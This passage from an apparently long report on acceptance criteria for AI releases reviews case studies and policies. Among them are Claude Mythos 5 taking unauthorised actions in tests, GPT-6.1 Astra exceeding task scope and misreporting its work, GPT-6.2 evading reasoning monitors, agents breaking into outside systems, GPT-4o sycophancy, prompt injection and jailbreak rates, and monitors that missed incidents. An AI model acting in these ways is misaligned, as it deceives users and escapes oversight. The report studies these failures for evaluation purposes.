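OpenAI says it fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, but it gives no repair times for UK AISI's findings. NIST (2025), which houses CAISI, confirms that the testing led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI confirms the collaboration. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so OpenAI is the only source for the one-day figure.

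OpenAI also doesn't describe a retest, or say whether it repaired the software flaws, the agent's susceptibility to hijacking, or both. Removing any necessary step stops that chain of attack, but an attacker could still use any remaining weakness in another.

By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it had learned about from its bug bounty and external red-teaming, and was working on that one. It admits that the repairs took longer than it had hoped. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If one such jailbreak appeared every 50 days, this would leave five to ten days to repair each. Anthropic knew of none that had become public in more than six months, so the slow repairs had not made the prediction wrong. An unrepaired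 jailbreak is less dangerous only as long as its finder keeps it private.

Fixing every known jailbreak also does not protect traffic that never passes through the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed such a failure in a later risk report. Retesting the filters could not have revealed it, because they were not running on those conversations. The article adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not asked for one.

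### One incident, replayed

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took an unauthorised action during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute. Anthropic published a replay study in October. In a replay study, researchers give a model the record of an earlier run up to a chosen point and let it continue from there, repeating this many times. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the same action in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

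This is good evidence of improvement on that scenario for a buyer thinking of replacing Mythos 5 with one of those models. The low figures should still be reported with a sample size, because a model that did nothing wrong in 20 replays could have a true rate of misbehavior of up to 14%.

The 83% also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would misbehave over a whole task, because every replay started at a point the model had reached in a run that went wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in the original tests, researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. The other models continued from a history that Mythos 5 had written. On their own, they might never have reached that point, or they might have gone wrong somewhere else.

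Results were less reassuring in another scenario, a simulated version of a different incident that Anthropic built for its September assessment. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, about the same as in the October replays, but the rate for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was still roughly 30%. The October study may have used different comparison models, so the scenarios may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic also warns that the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, a developer who had closed the whole class of failure because one scenario gave a rate between 0% and 13% would have had to reopen it.

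Anthropic's pre-release tests did not originally cover the kinds of incidents in its September assessment. They do now, but the company thinks other gaps are likely. The UK institute found that other models also took similar unauthorised actions in simulated tests, so replacing one model does not remove the problem.

These incidents happened with the safeguards for released products switched off, so Anthropic checked separately whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its September assessment. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A failure can be fixed in a product while the model inside it still misbehaves, so the record should state whether the product or the model passed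 the retest.

### Whether open findings should block release

A serious open finding is a strong reason to block a release. The office knows about the fault, somebody else can probably find it, and the vendor will have less reason to hurry once it has been paid. But blocking release for every open finding would stop almost every product. In the Gray Swan competition on prompt injection, all 13 models failed at least once. Delay also leaves people with more wrong answers if the existing telephone service is less accurate than the assistant would be.

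A workable rule is to stop the release for any open finding that breaches a blocking criterion, and to give less severe findings an owner and an expiry date. The block can apply to only part of the product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026, then resumed most of its training but kept some environments paused until people could review them by hand. Similarly, the office could launch an assistant that explains the benefit rules, with its access to claimants' files switched off.

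Even a rule limited to serious findings gives a vendor a reason to test less. Suppose two vendors' assistants each have ten serious faults, and each week of red-teaming has a 20% chance of finding any given fault. On average, a vendor that tests for one week will find two faults, and one that tests for five weeks will find about seven. If both repair everything they find, both can truthfully report no open findings, but the first will release sooner with about eight unknown faults, and the second later with about three.

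Developers may also control who tests their models. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept a Claude model out of pre-release testing by the UK institute. We can't infer the motive from that alone, but it shows that a government tester may depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI likewise describes its agreements with the US and UK bodies as voluntary. If outside findings could block a release, some developers might be less willing to allow outside testing.

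The office can reduce this problem by choosing the testers itself and fixing the amount of testing in the contract. It should also ask for the vendor's full log of findings, including closed ones, and the number of hours spent testing, because a short log is much weaker evidence after 20 hours than after 2,000.

Paying for findings also helps. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for less general ones, and its program has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Participants try to make the model answer a fixed set of eight harmful biological questions, so the program tests one risk intensively, and other risks need different tests. A benefits office could include a similar incentive in its contract by giving the vendor extra time, without penalty, to repair any serious fault the vendor reports before the office's testers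 find it.

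## Case reports from released and withheld systems

A benefits office can write blocking criteria and retest every repair, but somebody still has to stop the release when most of the evidence looks good. Developers and regulators have described several such decisions. In three cases from 2025, a product went into use with a fault that did not show up in its overall measures. In a fourth, from September 2026, OpenAI held back a model that was more capable than the one it was selling.

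### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for invented facts and deception served mainly to track progress. Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried the update in an *A/B test*, which gives different versions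 to different users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the favourable test and trial results against the expert testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the update.

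Early use and user feedback made the problem clear within two days of the full rollout. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test judged the result by the same kind of rating. This made the test weaker evidence than it looked, because a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI believes that the new signal also helped to weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings may not be the whole cause of the sycophancy, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

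OpenAI published no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the failures were concentrated. It did point to people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not focused on. The housing assistant would face similar conversations. If a claimant writes that she will stop paying rent until her appeal is heard, a reply that praises her resolve may well be rated higher than one that warns her about eviction, so a caseworker has to mark the reply.

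OpenAI afterwards committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or the testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often a release goes well after testers find the model slightly off. If they feel that way about every second update, a rule that blocks a release whenever testers are uneasy would stop half of all releases. A vague warning is more useful as a reason to run another test than as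 a reason to block a release. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations felt wrong, written new test cases like them, and waited a few days for people to grade the model's responses.

### Claude on different routes

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the servers and software that run Claude made some of its replies worse. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the share of requests sent to the wrong servers.

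| Requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | Share sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| At first, from 5 August | About 0.8% |
| In the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

Bedrock and Vertex AI are cloud services that give customers access to Claude. A Vertex AI customer would almost never have encountered this fault, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

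The share of users affected is much larger than the initial share of requests because each user sends many requests. At a steady 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to get that user's follow-up messages too, so some users were affected much more than others.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's own servers. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not reach the outside cloud services.

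The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. It sometimes made Claude discard the word it had rated most likely. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, partly because the fault depended on how many requests the chips were handling together. An older workaround had hidden the fault, but engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

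Users were the first to notice the problem, which Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks had missed. Their early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the fault does not show in the final score. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

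A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to detect the first fault from an average score. Suppose the wrong servers lowered the share of acceptable replies from 91% to 61%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share would fall by 0.24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Anthropic would need more than 220,000 test cases before the change and the same number after it. In the worst hour, the overall share would fall by 4.8 points, and about 700 cases in each test would be enough if the second test ran on the live service during that hour. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 30 cases on each. Server type can be used as a slice, as language can, though probably only the company that runs the servers would think to do so.

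Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one and adding a check for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, but it did not announce a new pass mark.

A comparable report from April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The first, on 4 March, reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. The tests were accurate, but Anthropic had misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed, and it reversed the change on 7 April after they objected.

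The second change contained a fault that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

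None of the three changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. A buyer who tested the model through the API would therefore not have found the faults in Claude Code.

Users again complained before the company identified the problems itself. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of her findings.

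Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also wants more staff to use exactly the version that customers get. The 2025 remedies applied to the servers, so they would probably not have caught these changes to the product around the model.

### A driverless taxi and a stopped school bus

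A driving system is less open-ended than a chatbot. It can steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and traffic law often determines which of these is right. In Texas, for example, a driver who meets a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. A tester can define this slice in advance and stage it, and the vehicle clearly passes or fails.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had a strong overall record. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats the company's own figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. But in autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

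Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off to clear the way.

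The crash figures could not have shown this, because the cars hit nobody. In the Claude case, the affected requests were at first too few to change the average. Here, however often the cars passed stopped buses, the crash rate would not have changed until a car hit a child. A low crash rate is good evidence about crashes, but it does not count dangerous acts that have not yet caused harm.

Waymo says its own monitoring found the first known incident, on 22 September. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that NHTSA began investigating in October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. Good Morning America reports that cameras on the buses recorded them. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually get on and off buses.

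Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent repair. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which formally recorded the repair already made to every affected vehicle. Five of the Austin incidents happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, though some of the cars involved may not yet have been updated.

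Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who cited the company's pedestrian record but did not use it to excuse the violations. The record is still relevant to whether all the cars should be taken off the road. If they really cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, removing them all over the school bus violations could lead to more injuries than it prevents. The school district's request was much narrower and would have kept most of the safety benefit.

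The repaired software prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way. This changes a driving rule, but the recall form describes no change to Waymo's written release criteria.

The incidents continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

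The November repair may have worked as intended, since the car did stop. The software could therefore pass a retest that left out the remote staff, even though children at the roadside faced the same danger. A criterion such as "the car never passes a bus with its stop arm out" needs to cover the remote staff too.

Waymo has since recalled vehicles over two other specific situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Both slices are easy to describe now, but even in driving, where the correct action is often clear, the difficult part is thinking of such situations in advance.

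### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had begun releasing earlier that month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Its failures were in staying within the limits of a task and accurately reporting its work to users.

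These strengths and weaknesses are probably connected. An agent that works around obstacles will finish more tasks, but the user wants some of those obstacles there. Suppose the housing assistant can't open a claimant's file and gets into it another way. It may answer the claimant's question correctly, and a score for completed tasks would count this as a success.

OpenAI's own testers found the problem before release, using tests that measured these behaviours separately from capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, lists one group of tests on obeying restrictions and another on deceiving users. OpenAI had also described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the company had a recent standard for judging the new model.

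Few details of the decision are public. The best-sourced come from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work to the user. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that, according to Jain, the model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

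Other details aren't attributed to a named person, including the planned October launch and the claim that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a separate New York Times report that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards. These accounts include no scores, sample sizes or pass marks, so a reader can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the pass marks before the tests.

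OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most evaluations, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened access to the less restricted versions.

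OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how it reported its work, and soon released another with a known weakness in the same area. The second model's weakness may have been much smaller, or the first model's habit of exceeding its scope may have been the deciding reason for withholding it. OpenAI may also have relied on the extra monitoring or accepted a lower standard. Outsiders would need both models' results, measured against the same published limit, to choose between these explanations. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the withheld model. Digital Trends reports only that OpenAI planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

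The decision differs from OpenAI's practice in April 2025, when it used deception tests mostly to track progress and did not let them directly block launches. It fits the promise the company made after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny in September 2026 because its agents had broken into outside systems, and that pressure may have mattered more than the promise.

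### Missing denominators

One case of each failure is enough to show that good overall results don't rule it out. Estimating how often such failures happen would also require knowing how many releases passed the same checks without trouble, a number developers rarely publish. OpenAI came close in its GPT-4o account, which mentions five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal rate is 0.5% to 72%.

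The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. A bad release reaches many users, and some complain publicly. When a test stops a bad release, the developer may be the only one who knows. Suppose acceptance criteria stop 20 bad releases and miss five, and the press learns of all five misses but only one of the stops. The criteria would seem to have failed in five cases out of six, when they had actually stopped 20 of 25 bad releases. The Free Press Journal calls the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but there may have been other cases that were never publicized.

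Some failures are more likely to become public than others. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, Claude Code's customers are programmers who can analyse their own session files, and Austin's school buses carry cameras. A Somali-speaking claimant who gets wrong advice about housing support may never find out it was wrong. Public case reports therefore probably underrepresent the small groups that slice criteria are supposed to protect.

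Once people know about the flattery or the school buses, anyone can propose a criterion that would have caught either one. Before release, those two criteria would have been among hundreds of plausible ones, each of which requires test cases and may reject a good system. These case reports can help an office decide which criteria to put on its list, but they can't show how many harmful releases a longer list would prevent.

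Developers wrote most of these accounts, including the form that Waymo filed with the regulator, and chose what to disclose. Their admissions are more credible than their reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake. Their explanations of what caused a fault and their figures for its extent are harder to check. Outside records added to Waymo's account, which linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The school district counted 19 incidents, which may have had more than one cause, and federal investigators documented another incident after the repair. A buyer can ask a vendor for comparable records, starting with how many versions it tested, blocked and withdrew over the past year.

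## Acceptance criteria in laws, standards and company policies

A vendor's records of blocked and withdrawn versions show what it did, while laws, standards and published policies state what it had to do, or promised to do, before a release. These documents can't show whether the vendor kept its promises, or whether keeping them prevented any harm. But a buyer can still take criteria from them and ask a vendor for the evidence that its own policy requires.

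The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, sets detailed duties for *high-risk* systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A housing assistant in the EU would probably count as high-risk if it recommended approving claims, but not if it only explained the rules. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sets extra duties for the most powerful. Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

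The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including programs that read X-rays. Its guidance is formally non-binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA also decides on their applications. In 2025, Waymo published guidelines for approving new versions of driving software.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian law and the EU code. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

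| Document | Thresholds fixed before testing? | Slices named? | Adversarial testing required? | Must findings be resolved? | Who can make an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, by the provider | Test data must suit the groups concerned, with no pass mark for each | Systems must resist attacks | Remaining risk must be acceptable | A national authority, for a limited time and urgent public reasons |
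| AI Act and code, most powerful models | Yes, usually as risk tiers that the developer defines | By type of severe risk | Yes | Remaining risk must be acceptable | No exception, but the developer judges what is acceptable |
| FDA guidance | Yes, for planned changes | Yes, by patient group | Under separate cybersecurity guidance | A change that fails its criteria falls outside the plan | The FDA, after a new application |
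| Waymo's guidelines | Yes, but Waymo keeps the figures private | Yes, by situation and type of road user | Staged conflicts and a cybersecurity criterion | Reviewers weigh the remaining risk | Waymo's own safety committees |
| OpenAI's frameworks | For some test scores, but not for the final decision | By type of severe risk | Red-teaming is part of the evidence | Remaining risk must be acceptable | OpenAI's leadership |
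| Anthropic's policy | Mostly in words | By type of severe risk | Anthropic does it and reports on it | The response depends on the danger and on what a repair would take | Anthropic, by revising the policy |

The table leaves out two sets of documents on how to test. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it and reporting the results with their uncertainty. The ISO/IEC 42119 series applies older international software testing standards to AI and includes a separate part on red-teaming. An office that required a vendor to follow both would still have to decide how many wrong answers to accept.

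### Criteria that an outsider can enforce

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This is the clearest legal statement of the idea behind an acceptance criterion, but the Act sets no thresholds itself. One provider might allow 3% wrong answers and another 15%, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that 15% did not suit the purpose. The Act also sets no consumer's risk (the allowed chance of passing a system that should fail), so a provider could pass a small test without showing that the true error rate is below its limit.

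Article 10 requires test data that are sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts at manipulation and to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe performance for specific groups where appropriate. The benefits office could therefore expect such a provider to disclose the Somali failure rate, but these articles don't block the sale over a poor Somali result if the provider has set only an overall threshold.

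These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can judge how well they work. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as benefit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The code of practice adds risk acceptance criteria. For each severe risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers of capability, explains which tier is acceptable with which safeguards, and leaves a safety margin. It can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The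 developer therefore designs the tests, sets the limits and judges the results itself, although the Commission can ask to see the work.

The FDA has a stricter arrangement for updates. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes under it without a new application, provided the new version meets its criteria.

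Suppose a plan for a program that detects hip fractures requires every new version to find at least 95% of all fractures and at least 90% of subtle ones. A version that found 99% overall but only 85% of the subtle ones could not be released under the plan. The FDA doesn't require those particular slices, but its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting performance for subgroups defined by features such as age, sex and severity of disease. Such a plan comes closer to a blocking criterion than any other arrangement in the table, because an agency that earns nothing from the sale agrees to the limit before anyone has seen the result.

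Waymo's guidelines combine a dozen criteria without averaging them. One concerns the predicted rate of collisions, an aggregate score. Others concern particular situations, such as avoiding a crash that another road user is about to cause, obeying traffic law, and driving near pedestrians and cyclists. A low predicted collision rate is therefore not enough for approval.

Waymo's guidelines already included traffic law when its cars began passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025. Having the right criterion does not ensure that a company tests for the situation in which its product fails.

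### Scores that start a review

The *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

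Most of these thresholds are descriptions in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model fits them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People can disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-protected". The Critical threshold for self-improvement is easier to check. A model meets it by bringing about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

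The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI uses test scores to decide on safeguards. OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model, with a performance level chosen in advance for each test. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model has the capability. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

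A score can therefore trigger a review, but people decide the outcome. The framework doesn't list the performance levels, so outsiders can't check whether a model exceeded one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, suggests that this reliance on judgement is common. It found capability thresholds in nine company policies, but only those of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

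The slices in these policies are types of catastrophe, and OpenAI has developed its criteria for some types further than for others. It still calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand. Its tiers for loss of control are also mostly exploratory.

No company framework of this kind would protect a Somali-speaking claimant. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An assistant could mislead every Somali speaker in the city without causing harm close to either threshold. An office that reads that a model "passed" such a framework learns something about catastrophic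 misuse, but still doesn't know whether the model gives accurate housing advice.

OpenAI has added checkpoints since its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

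OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It treats a full *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. Evaluation awareness would then be a reason to stop instead of a caveat in a report. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

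### Results that would have changed the decision

Developers publish long *system cards*, reports on the testing of a new model, but often give every score without saying which score would have stopped the release. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) makes this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of the High threshold, without explaining what result would have put them over it.

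Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, a much newer model, drew the same complaint in November 2026. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. thezvi agrees with that decision but wants to know how much higher the numbers would have had to be. Would 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 have been enough?

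Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be hard to apply even though it contains a number. One way a model can reach it is by doubling the speed of the company's AI progress. Anthropic concluded that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not do this. But thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave a factor of two or more. METR had also estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3, though for a later internal model.

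As with the three safety failures in 90 cases in *PresenceBench*, whether Mythos 5.2 passes depends on what the evidence has to show. If it must show a factor of at least two for the threshold to count as reached, the model did not reach it. If it must show a factor below two for the model to be cleared, the interval is too wide. The policy should specify which rule applies, and for a serious risk it should require evidence that the factor is below two.

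Anthropic's policy also covers a speed-up that the company "expects", not just one it has observed. thezvi reports that the day after the release, Anthropic updated its *S-1*, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. In it, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The system card and the S-1 may be consistent, since the card concerns a released model and the S-1 concerns the company's overall progress. Someone who read only the system card would still have misjudged where Anthropic stood relative to the threshold.

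The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, leaves similar questions about attacks open. In prompt injection tests where the model operated a computer with safeguards on, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time, up from 14.3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic released the model and, to its credit, disclosed the worse result. A buyer also needs to know what limit, if any, applied to this rate.

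Anthropic had resolved some findings about Opus 4.8 only for certain customers. The model had become worse in some conversations about mental health, mainly when customers used it through the API without their own instructions. Anthropic reduced the problem on its consumer service, claude.ai, by strengthening the standing instructions there. A benefits office that built its assistant on the API would have had to write and test its own instructions.

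Anthropic also produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8, because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic discounted those results. Under a comparable rule, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if a model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

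Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the last release is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. A fixed limit on risk would detect this cumulative increase.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that would take developers little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong, whether they recorded this before testing, and how long people had to interpret the results before release. The checklist covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could complete every item and still have run a poor test or chosen a reckless limit.

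### The developers' case for judgement

Developers have good reasons not to base acceptance on a score alone. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that drafted the jailbreak scale, argues in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that methods for measuring AI safety are still immature and that researchers agree on little. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score greatly. The Forum recommends testing both intended use and deliberate attack, because either alone misses important risks, but it recommends no pass marks.

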